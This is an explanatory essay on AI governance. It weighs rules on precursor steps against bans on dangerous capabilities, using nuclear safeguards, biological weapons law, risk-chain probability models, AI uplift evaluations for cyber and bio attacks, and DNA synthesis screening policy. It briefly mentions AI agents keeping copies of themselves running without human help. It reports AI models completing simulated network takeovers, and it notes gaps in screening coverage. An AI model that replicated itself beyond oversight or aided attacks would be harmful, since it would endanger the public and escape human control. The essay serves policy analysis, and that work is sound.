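# Restricting enabling steps or dangerous capabilities in AI governance

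## Two places to put a restriction: the enabling step or the dangerous capability

Some rules about dangerous technologies forbid the dangerous thing itself, while others control a material, tool or skill that people need to obtain it. AI governance, meaning the laws, company policies and international proposals that deal with risks from artificial intelligence, has both kinds, and people who draft new rules have to decide which kind to write.

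Nuclear weapons illustrate the choice. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, so a state that wants a uranium bomb has to mine ore, process it, enrich it (raise the share of uranium-235) and build a device around the result. A rule could ban the bomb itself or require inspections at enrichment plants. The ban covers every route to a bomb, including unforeseen ones, but a breach may go undetected until a weapon exists. Inspections give earlier warning, but they add some cost for every power company that buys ordinary reactor fuel from the plants, and they do nothing about a state that steals its material.

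The bomb in this example is the *endpoint*, the dangerous capability or outcome that the rule is meant to prevent. Enrichment is a *precursor*, meaning a step, input or simpler capability that helps make the endpoint possible. It is also the *rate-limiting step*, the one that most holds back progress to the endpoint because it is the slowest, least likely to succeed or most costly. In *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes enrichment as the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons.

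A *chokepoint* is a step that most routes to the endpoint must pass through and that someone can control. A rate-limiting step need not be a chokepoint. For example, the hardest part of a project may be a manual skill that takes years in a laboratory to learn, which can't be seized at a border. *Spillover* is the loss a restriction causes to beneficial uses it wasn't aimed at, such as the power company's extra fuel cost.

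The same choice comes up with AI. An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a written question, into an output, such as an answer or code. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve, rather than writing its behaviour line by line.

Those numbers are the model weights. They fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run or alter the model without repeating the training.

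An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It works through a task by repeatedly taking an action, reading the result and picking the next action. Agents might eventually be able to keep copies of themselves running without human help. One precursor would be the ability to obtain computing power.

### A ban by purpose: biological weapons

The *Biological Weapons Convention*, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, places its restriction almost entirely on the dangerous capability. According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, its 189 states parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain microbes or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in kinds or amounts that medicine, protection or other peaceful work cannot justify. The ban is not limited to a list of germs.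 A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but if it grows them by the ton and has no vaccine programme, its government is in breach.

The drafters of this wording in 1972 could not have had in mind a company that prints DNA to order and posts it to the customer. Yet in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026), the legal scholar Ayelet Berman argues that the convention already obliges states to prevent misuse of pathogens built from synthetic DNA, since the duty applies regardless of how the agent came about. She also finds that most states do not explicitly require DNA sellers to check their orders, so a duty broad enough to cover a new technology can still leave the people who work with it without instructions.

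The Biological Weapons Convention is weak on enforcement because it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff for about two decades, as President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. That history is only moderate evidence against purpose-based bans, since a ban with inspectors might have done better. But inspectors would have had a hard job. Vaccine makers also own fermenters and freezers full of pathogens, and an inspector can't directly observe the purpose that makes them illegal.

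Negotiators are still working on the gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes an August 2026 session of a working group whose remit includes compliance and verification. The group then had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a 2027 review conference. Transfer controls, which are a precursor rule, were among the most contested subjects. Some states prioritised access to biological materials and know-how for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep their authority to refuse transfers that could help a weapons programme.

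### Counting material: nuclear safeguards

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 combines both kinds of rule. In Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. In Article III, they accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses these safeguards to verify that nobody has diverted the material to weapons. Article IV affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article III requires the IAEA to avoid hampering economic and technological development.

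The checks resemble a financial audit. The state keeps accounts of what each facility receives, produces, ships and loses. IAEA inspectors compare the records, take their own measurements, apply seals and install surveillance equipment. At the end of each period, the agency states how much material is unaccounted for. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), the IAEA's template for these arrangements, concentrates the checks on stages where the material could readily be used in a weapon and does not cover mining or ore processing.

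Under the same template, the aim is timely detection when a state diverts "significant quantities" of material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Because unknown purposes are included, inspectors avoid the problem of proving intent that arises with biological weapons. An unexplained shortfall is already a matter for the agency's board, even if nobody has shown that anyone intended to build a bomb.

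The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines one significant quantity as 8 kg of plutonium, or as highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. That amounts to about 28 kg of uranium at 90 percent enrichment, or 125 kg at 20 percent.

These numbers have found their way into arguments about AI. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 essay, maintains that a ban on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) must take effect before the harm does. As models it cites concrete precursors that nuclear treaties supposedly banned, among them 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and delivery systems that carry 500 kg over 300 km. None of the three is a treaty ban. (The essay's other example, a ban on nuclear tests of any yield, does come from a treaty,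 though one that has not entered into force.)

A significant quantity is a planning figure for inspections. The IAEA defines it as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure allows for losses during manufacture, and the IAEA warns against confusing it with a critical mass. A state may lawfully hold many times 8 kg of plutonium if the material stays under safeguards and in peaceful use. Smaller amounts are also controlled. Under the 1972 template, a state can ask the IAEA to exempt no more than one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium in total, apart from a few special uses such as gram quantities in instruments.

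The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kg, determines how often inspectors visit. George Moore explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025) that the agency schedules inspections so that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for its own purposes. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted that number, and he calls the agency chronically underfunded. The 8 kg threshold therefore partly reflects budgets and politics among member states, as well as physics.

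The missile figure comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which seven industrial countries formed in 1987 and which now has 35 members. The MTCR describes itself as an informal political understanding that imposes no legally binding obligations. Its members follow a common export policy, with a strong presumption against exporting complete rockets or drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, or major subsystems of them. The guidelines absolutely prohibit only the export of factories for such systems. They do not stop members from building the systems for themselves, and the regime has no provisions for verifying compliance.

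In 2003 the members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) added a catch-all rule, which requires each of them to be able to control exports of unlisted items that may be intended for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This test of purpose lets members control items that a numerical threshold misses, either because they fall just below it or because it doesn't measure them.

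The essay's broader point still holds after the correction: a rule needs lines people can measure. But anyone who wants to copy nuclear safeguards for AI should copy how they actually work. The 8 kg figure determines how closely inspectors watch. The offence is diversion, and the NPT has no threshold below which a state may put plutonium into a bomb.

### Why fissile material suits a precursor rule

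Safeguards have a great advantage in their subject matter. Fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, does unusually well on four questions that apply to any precursor rule:

1. Is the step necessary for the endpoint?
2. Are there substitute routes, that is, other ways past the step when the usual way is blocked?
3. Can anyone see when someone crosses it?
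4. Can a rule separate it from ordinary use?

Obtaining fissile material is about as clear an example of a necessary step as there is. In *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, Friess, Kütt and colleagues call these materials essential for all types of nuclear explosives. They are also scarce, and the Union of Concerned Scientists considers the lack of them the main constraint on building a weapon. Long-range rockets are less essential, because a state can deliver a bomb by aeroplane, and the MTCR doesn't cover crewed aircraft.

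A state that cannot enrich uranium can instead irradiate it in a reactor and separate plutonium from the spent fuel. The separation is a chemical process that is easier than enrichment but needs heavy shielding against radiation. The routes to weapon material are few and well understood, so the IAEA can map them for each state as "acquisition paths", sequences of steps that end in one significant quantity of weapon-usable metal. The agency does this without judging whether the state intends to follow any of them. The protection gained by blocking one path depends on which others remain open.

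Two of the remaining paths, secret plants and existing material, have caused real trouble. Inspectors were concentrating on declared facilities when undeclared material and activities came to light in some states in the 1990s. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model for an additional agreement that gives it more information and wider access. As for existing material, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that the world held about 1,240 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 570 tons of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. The plutonium alone amounts to about 71,000 significant quantities of 8 kg each. A thief who obtained one of them would skip the rate-limiting step of producing the material.

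Detecting a move toward a nuclear weapon depends partly on physics and partly on time. Inspectors can weigh and sample metal, and large plants are hard to hide. The IAEA estimates how long a state with every other preparation complete would need to turn material into weapon components: 7 to 10 days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months from spent fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. A check early in the chain therefore leaves months to react, compared with days at the last stage. However, the Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the IAEA has limited ability to independently verify a country's declared stock.

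The fourth question is *separability*, or how far a rule can restrict a step without also restricting legitimate work that uses it. Typical power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent, far below the 20 percent threshold for highly enriched uranium, so a tight rule above that threshold hardly affects electricity supply. Highly enriched uranium still has some civilian and naval uses. A report by the physicist Frank von Hippel, as summarised by the trade publication Exchange Monitor, put weapon-grade uranium in non-weapon use at about 7 tons, mostly for ship propulsion, research reactors and medical isotopes. That would be enough for 100 simple bombs, but von Hippel judged that the world could phase out these uses within a few decades.

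Civilian and weapons uses are much harder to separate for enrichment plants than for the material. A commercial plant that makes reactor fuel can be reconfigured to make uranium for weapons, so safeguards put inspectors inside such plants rather than forbid them. The uses of rockets are even harder to separate. The MTCR states that it does not seek to impede national space programmes, but in the same passage calls the technology of a space launcher "virtually identical" to that of a ballistic missile. An export official reviewing an application for a rocket engine can learn little about its intended use from the engine and has to judge the buyer.

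## How a chain of steps behaves when one step is restricted

An inspector at an enrichment plant and an official who reviews rocket exports each control one step in the chain that leads to a finished weapon. How much either one lowers the chance of that weapon being built depends on the other steps and on what a blocked buyer does next.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use both to compare the points at which AI companies promise extra safeguards. They estimate the yearly harm from a given kind of attack as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. The chain of steps supplies the chance of success. If an attacker must complete every step, it is a product:

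P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₂ is the chance that someone who has completed the first step completes the second, p₃ is the chance that someone who has completed the first two completes the third, and so on. By the chain rule of probability, the product is then exact, even if the steps are not independent of each other.

Often there is more than one way past a step. If any one route is enough, and success on one has no bearing on success on another, the chance of getting past the step is

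p(step) = 1 − ∏(1 − r)

where r is the chance of success on each route and ∏ means "multiply these together". Each (1 − r) is the chance that a route fails. Their product is the chance that every route fails, and whatever remains is the chance that at least one works. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combine steps and routes by the same two rules in nine models of cyberattacks.

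### Chances multiply

If four steps, A, B, C and D, have success chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.5, their product is 0.018, so slightly fewer than two attempts in a hundred succeed.

| Change to the chain | Chance of overall success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.018 |
| Halve the chance at any one step | 0.009 |
| Make A, B and D certain | 0.05 |
| Add a second independent route past C, also at 0.05 | about 0.035 |
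| Raise C to 0.5 | 0.18 |

Halving A to 0.45 brings the total down to 0.009, and so does halving C to 0.025, so if only the total matters, the regulator has no reason to prefer restricting C, the hardest step. If a rule would stop half the people who reach it at any step, the regulator may as well put it where it is cheapest to run, does the least damage to legitimate users and is hardest to get round.

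A licence or a check on orders usually stops some share of the people it applies to, so a proportional reduction seems more natural than a fixed one. The answer would change if rules removed a fixed number of percentage points. Taking 0.04 off A would leave the total at about 0.017, while taking 0.04 off C would leave it at 0.0036.

As long as C stays at 0.05, the total cannot exceed 0.05, about 2.8 times the starting figure, even if A, B and D all become certain. A tool that raises A from 0.9 to its maximum of 1 increases the total by a ninth, whereas one that raises C from 0.05 to 0.5 increases it tenfold. So a regulator who wants to add an obstacle can choose any step, but one who wants to know which new tools to worry about should look at C first.

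Restricting one route reduces the chance of success less when there are substitutes. With a second independent route at 0.05, the chance of getting past C is 0.0975, and the total chance of success nearly doubles, to about 0.035. Closing one route brings it back to 0.018. With ten such routes, the total is about 0.14, and closing one lowers it only to about 0.13. Anterola and colleagues apply this to biological attacks, where they think both acquisition and delivery have several routes. An analyst who enters either stage as a single small probability will understate the chance of success.

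The substitute-route formula can also overstate the chance of success, because it assumes an attacker who can afford to try every route. An attacker with the money for only one attempt will pick the best route, and closing it lowers their chance only by the difference between that route and the next best. The formula can also overstate the chance when routes depend on the same missing skill, since they then tend to fail together. In the extreme case, where two routes always succeed or fail together, adding the second leaves the total at 0.018.

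### Durations add up

Now suppose that the same four steps take 1, 2, 12 and 1 months, one after the other, for a total of 16 months. Doubling the length of C makes the project take 28 months, while doubling B makes it 18 and doubling A or D makes it 17. In this case, a rule that multiplies the time a step takes causes the longest delay when it applies to the slowest step. Tools that save time also have the most effect on that step. Halving C would shorten the project to 10 months, while making A, B and D instantaneous would shorten it only to 12.

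Substitute routes limit the delay. If another way past C takes 15 months, a rule that stretches C from 12 months to 24 will delay the project by only three months, because the builder will switch. Overlapping work can also limit the delay. If B can run alongside C, the project takes 14 months, and doubling the length of B doesn't change that.

The term "rate-limiting step" can mean the slowest step, the one least likely to succeed or the most expensive one, and these can be different steps. One step might take a year and nearly always work, while another takes an afternoon and nearly always fails. The slowest step matters for arguments that a restriction would gain time, perhaps to develop a vaccine or negotiate a treaty. The IAEA's estimates of how quickly a state could turn material into weapon components belong to this kind of argument. The step least likely to succeed matters for arguments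 that hardly anyone will ever reach the endpoint. The claim that only a government could reach it usually rests on cost. Costs add up across steps as durations do, but a project also stops when the money runs out.

A low chance of success can merely delay people if they are free to try again. Suppose a step takes a week and works one time in 20. Someone who keeps trying will need 20 weeks on average, and has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding within that time. A low chance will keep people out permanently only if something stops them from retrying, such as expense or the risk of being caught. Lack of skill may also keep them out, because a person who fails for that reason will probably fail again in the same way.

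### Tools that ease only some of the steps

Most AI tools help with part of a chain, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. The disagreement goes back to *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020), which modelled a harmful biological release as a "risk chain" that runs from the intention to cause harm to an idea, a design, laboratory work and finally release.

In their model, Sandberg and Nelson assume that actors' power follows a power law, with many weak actors and very few strong ones. They also assume that an actor's chance of completing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from almost zero to almost certain. They found that if a release occurred, the person or group behind it would probably be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. With fewer steps, however, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

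A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one, and that a weak actor has a 0.1 chance of succeeding at each step and a strong actor has a 0.9 chance. With four steps, the expected number of successes is 0.1 for the weak group and about 0.66 for the strong actor. With three steps the figures are 1 and 0.73, so the weak group is ahead, and with two they are 10 and 0.81. Removing a step multiplies the weak group's expected successes by ten and the strong actor's by only about 1.1.

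Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) rely on this result in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. ESM3 is an AI model for designing proteins. A user supplies a partial description of a protein, such as a stretch of its sequence or its intended function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps in the risk chain, effectively shortening it, and they want European regulators to require its developer to assess and reduce the risk.

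Qureshi and colleagues contrast their view with that of Peppin, Reuel and colleagues in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They describe that paper as holding that a biological tool adds meaningfully to real-world risk only if it can "unilaterally affect the chain". Peppin and colleagues make a weaker claim. They argue that access to information is only one part of the chain, and that an attack may remain unlikely even if AI improves that access, because the later steps need materials, laboratories and practical skill. They ask for studies of the whole chain and call it irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI will increase the risk.

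The experiments behind their assessment were limited. In a study by the research organisation RAND with 45 participants, groups with a language model and the internet did not produce significantly better attack plans than groups with the internet alone. A study of 100 people by the AI company OpenAI also found no statistically significant benefit. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how better information affects the later steps. Both experiments used models that developers have long surpassed, so they are weak evidence about today's systems. The argument about the later steps doesn't depend on these experiments.

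The product formula partly supports both sides. If seven steps each have a 0.5 chance of success, the chance of completing all of them is about 0.008. A tool that raises four of the steps to 0.9 increases the total to about 0.08, roughly ten times as high. If one of the other three steps is made so hard that its chance falls to 0.001, the total starts at about 16 in a million, and the same tool raises it to about 164 in a million. That is still a tenfold increase, but the total can't exceed one in a thousand while that step stays as hard.

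Peppin and colleagues are writing about the level of risk, and Qureshi and colleagues about the change in it. A tenfold rise in a very small chance deserves a regulator's attention if the outcome would be bad enough, as it might well be for a pandemic. But help with several steps shortens the chain only if it brings the chance of completing a step close to 1. Sandberg and Nelson themselves found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what an actor can do. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, notes their caveat that one much harder step might overturn their conclusion about which actors pose the greatest threat, and argues that such a step exists.

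Counting steps is also a poor way to measure a tool's effect, because the count depends on how one divides the chain. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their chain combines getting materials, getting into a laboratory and avoiding detection in a single step. If each were a separate step, ESM3 would ease four of nine, though its effect would be the same. The researchers also acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that they did not test them by measurement. To determine the tool's effect, one would have to estimate how much it raises the chance of success at each step, especially the hardest.

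The most useful part of the risk-chain paper for people writing rules may be its advice to make sure that the steps are difficult enough and "not easily bypassed". The substitute-route formula shows why preventing bypasses matters as much as making the steps difficult.

### Finding the costly steps in cyberattacks

Chains of steps are easier to study in computer security, where attacks are common and investigators write them up. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind looks for the steps where AI could make the most difference. Some stages of an attack have traditionally taken so much time or expertise that only well-funded groups could manage them. Rodriguez and colleagues think the main danger is that AI could let attackers complete those stages with much less time and expertise.

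The framework has four stages:

1. Researchers choose a set of typical attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded instances in which someone tried to use AI in a cyberattack, and settled on seven types. They compare the set to the basket of goods that economists use to track inflation.
2. They look for bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most in time, effort or knowledge, or that are hard to repeat against many targets. For this they used investigators' records of real breaches and asked security experts to estimate relative costs.
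3. They design tests of how far an AI model reduces the cost of each bottleneck. A test might compare the time a model needs with the time a person needs.
4. They run the tests and combine the results into a score for the model's likely effect on the cost of attacks.

This order of work is sensible because it keeps evaluators from spending effort on skills that attackers already have, where a slight improvement from AI changes little. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing tests focused heavily on exploiting software flaws and neglected other stages, such as avoiding detection, where AI showed significant potential.

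The weak point is measuring these costs, which Rodriguez and colleagues say is subjective and depends on the context. Their own experiment measured how many of 50 security puzzles a model could solve, rather than cost. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now outdated, solved 11. Estimating an attacker's savings from a solve rate also requires judging how closely the puzzles resemble the real task and what the attacker would otherwise have spent.

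The bottleneck also differs between kinds of attack. Anterola and colleagues needed success rates for the steps in taking over a company's network, so they borrowed figures from an expert study of ransomware, in which AI helped most with getting into the network and running malicious code. In a simulated network takeover, AI models had the most trouble with moving between machines and getting data out. The borrowed figures gave a success rate of about 0.084 for the whole chain. When Anterola and colleagues varied only those last two steps over a plausible range, the result ranged from about 0.05 to 0.12. They treat the estimate as a placeholder and exclude it from their headline totals.

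### Correlated steps and missing evidence

The product formula is exact only if each step's probability is for people who completed the earlier steps. Analysts often have probabilities for people in general instead. Suppose half of all would-be attackers are skilled, with a 0.9 chance of completing each of two steps, and half are unskilled, with a 0.1 chance at each. The average chance at each step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25. The true chance of completing both steps is 0.41, because most of the people who reach the second step are skilled.

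This kind of correlation can make a restriction look far more effective than it is. If a check before the first step turns away half of all applicants at random, it halves the number of successes. If it turns away the same number but catches only the unskilled, the overall success rate falls only from 0.41 to 0.405. The check's rejection rate is the same in both cases, so it would look equally impressive. Halving the chance of passing one step halves the overall success rate only if the chances of passing the later steps stay the same, and a check that experts can easily get round will change those chances.

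Anterola and colleagues left correlation between steps out of their cyber model. In their biological model, they estimated each step separately for attackers of a given skill level. This accounts for correlation, since a team good at one laboratory task is probably good at the next. Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one. They also tied the estimates to an AI model's test scores, which helps because a capable model is likely to raise an attacker's chances at several steps at once.

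A more basic problem with estimates for biological attacks is that there is no record of events to check them against. Analysts of cyberattacks can compare their estimates with breach reports and databases of known software flaws, and they can build test networks and count how often an attack succeeds. But sophisticated biological attacks in modern times have been so rare that Anterola and colleagues put their frequency at effectively zero, and nobody can observe how often such attempts succeed or how many people they harm. The numbers in a biological chain are therefore organised expert opinion, though more careful interviews can improve them.

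Even cyber estimates are uncertain. Murray and colleagues used nine experts in their main study and found wide disagreement on some quantities. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures at this stage.

When the inputs are this uncertain, a regulator can be more confident in a comparison between two rules than in a statement that the overall risk is acceptably low. If the true chance at step C in the four-step example could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2, the total could be anywhere from 0.0036 to 0.072, a twentyfold range, and the ceiling is just as uncertain. But halving the chance at one step halves the total whatever the starting values, provided that the other chances don't change.

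### Why a weakest-link assurance expires

The most common reassurance about AI and biological weapons is that AI may make the informational steps easy, but the physical and practical steps remain hard, so the whole chain remains unlikely to succeed. Anterola and colleagues accept this as a description of the present. They report that AI models score at or near the top of the scale on tests of planning and background knowledge, and well above the expert average on a test of practical laboratory problems, while trials that cover most of the chain show a small and uncertain benefit from AI.

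They treat this reassurance as "a monitored, time-limited assumption" rather than a permanent fact. Several recent systems are relevant to the steps it depends on. CRISPR-GPT helps people without specialist training plan gene-editing experiments. The Virtual Lab used AI to design 92 antibody fragments against the virus that causes Covid-19, and researchers then tested the fragments in a physical laboratory. LabOS connects AI agents to smart glasses and robots so that they can assist with experiments as they happen. These are tools for legitimate research, and none of them demonstrates a complete route to a weapon, but they suggest that hands-on skill may not stay scarce.

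Progress on the easy steps adds little to the total while the hard step stays restricted, but it makes a later breakthrough on the hard step more serious. In the four-step example, raising C from 0.05 to 0.5 raises the total from 0.018 to 0.18. If A, B and D have become certain by then, the same improvement raises the total from 0.05 to 0.5.

Cybersecurity gives an idea of how fast that can happen. Anterola and colleagues collected results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, got through 16 steps on average but completed none of its ten attempts. Of two models released that April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed two of ten, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed three of ten in a test reported that month and six of ten in a later one. Ten attempts is a small sample, and a simulation is easier to attack than a defended company.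 Still, an assurance based on the February result would have been out of date within about two months.

An assurance of this kind therefore needs regular tests of the hardest steps. In biology, most existing tests cover the informational steps instead, and Anterola and colleagues found none designed to measure whether AI helps with delivery. They propose a warning level that would respond only to gains at acquisition, formulation and delivery, because further gains in planning would provide little information. They can't use it yet because nobody has produced the step-by-step estimates it requires.

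## DNA synthesis screening as a biological chokepoint

Biologists can now order DNA instead of extracting it from a living thing. They paste the sequence they need, a string of the four chemical letters that make up DNA, into a company's website, and the company builds the molecule and posts it to them. Vaccine developers, drug companies and plant breeders use this service, but someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus from its genetic code might use it too. Several governments therefore want sellers to check the customer and the sequence before shipping, a practice called *synthesis screening*.

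The choice of this step goes back to 2006. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that an advisory board to the US government recommended that year that officials focus on the point when a customer orders synthetic DNA and a company supplies it. At that point the DNA passes through an identifiable company that has a record of the sale. Earlier, the design is only a file that anyone can copy or email, and later, the DNA is in a tube that looks like any other in a freezer.

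Hofman-Bang, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) give a second reason in *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. Older controls rely on lists of dangerous germs and specialised equipment, but the tools of modern biology are now so common and useful that governments could hardly restrict them all. The researchers regard synthesis as the exception because it is a critical step in so many projects.

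A chokepoint must lie on most routes to a biological weapon. Governments can clearly control DNA synthesis, but it is less certain that most routes pass through it. The state weapons programmes of the twentieth century began before anyone could order synthetic DNA, and used pathogens from nature or laboratory collections. Many governments now require a licence to hold listed pathogens, but synthesis can bypass this requirement because a person who has the genetic sequence may no longer need a sample. Screening restricts synthesis but not access to samples, so its value depends on the licensing rules staying in force.

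### What happens to an order

When a university researcher orders a gene for a vaccine study, the company first checks the customer. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues, 2026), this check covers who the customer is, whether the institution is genuine and whether the stated purpose is plausible. For companies with few compliance staff, *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum of basic identity checks, such as a verified institutional email address, an affiliation and a delivery address.

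Software then compares the sequence with databases of *sequences of concern*, the regulators' term for stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It can compare the DNA letters and the protein they encode, and it flags any match above a set threshold. AI-designed sequences are harder to detect this way because they may not closely resemble anything in the database.

A member of staff reviews each flagged order. Related organisms share many harmless genes, so the reviewer must decide whether the match matters. The reviewer also decides whether the customer has a good reason to want the sequence. For a sensitive order, the company may ask to see a licence or contact the institution's biosafety officer. It then ships the DNA or, if something seems wrong, refuses the order and reports it to the authorities. A vaccine researcher whose order is flagged can still get the DNA after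 a delay.

The reviewer of a flagged order has to judge the buyer, as an export official does for a rocket engine. But software can clear the unflagged orders, so far fewer cases need that judgement.

### The law in December 2026

US policy on DNA synthesis screening began with voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that tied screening to federal funding. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, anyone with federal life-sciences funding had to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from sellers that followed the framework.

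The requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* describes the resulting confusion, with the National Institutes of Health keeping to the 2024 version while other organisations stopped and waited for news.

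The replacement, NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, sets out its main terms. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) through a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Suppliers must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

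The biggest change from 2024 is that NIST will write the standards and test both screening services and suppliers against them. The earlier system relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Penalties are also heavier. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

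The policy takes effect in phases over 340 days and will be in full force in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University questions whether NIST will get the money to do so much in so little time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. A future administration could also revise the policy, since Congress hasn't written it into law.

NSTM-6 does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that also serves customers it does bind may screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S.3741) would close that gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January 2026. Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill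 that would require every provider that sells to US customers to screen, with audits and adversarial tests.

The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026, when NTI urged the sponsors to merge them and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. That Congress begins in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would go further, making screening mandatory for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union. Mehta and Hopkins report penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue and expect adoption in 2027. In June 2026, EU ministers reached a consensus on one directive in the wider package, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026).

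Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024 that covers customers, sequences and DNA-printing machines. New Zealand's government has proposed mandatory screening in a wider gene technology bill, but the bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. The United States, the EU, Britain and New Zealand all still lack a binding rule that covers every seller.

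### How many sellers screen

Only 69 of more than 700 known providers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Zakaria and colleagues take this figure from a global map of the industry by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation that develops screening standards.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), a group of companies that have screened voluntarily since 2009, gave a much higher figure in 2017, estimating that its members had about 80 percent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. The two figures are compatible because the first counts companies rather than output, and a few large firms make most of the DNA. Some of the other 630 or so companies may also screen without advertising it, and some are resellers rather than manufacturers. However, the 80 percent figure is nine years old, and the market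 has grown and spread since.

The share of DNA synthesis output that comes from companies that screen is a fair guide to how many ordinary orders are screened. It is a much weaker guide to whether screening will stop a determined buyer, who can try another company after a refusal. Each company that doesn't screen gives that buyer another option. Zakaria and colleagues therefore argue that the least strict sellers determine how much protection the system gives.

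Many of those sellers work in countries that have no screening rules. Researchers interviewed by IBBIS in 15 African countries reported that the companies they used did little or no screening. India ranks third in the number of domestic providers, yet *India's DNA synthesis landscape* (Namdeo and Ameneiros, 2026) finds that it has no dedicated framework for making and selling synthetic DNA. China has no national guidance either, although large Chinese firms such as BGI have joined the IGSC and attest that they screen.

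American law could influence some of these foreign sellers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers make 30 to 40 percent of world purchases. They suggest that a rule for everyone who sells to those buyers might reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, since foreign companies would have to comply to keep their American customers. This is an advantage over the slow negotiations on the Biological Weapons Convention, but the rule would not affect a small foreign firm that sells only to local laboratories.

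By 2030, the philanthropic fund Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the IBBIS count is close to the true rate of screening, meeting the first target requires that rate to increase eightfold within about four years.

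### What screening costs

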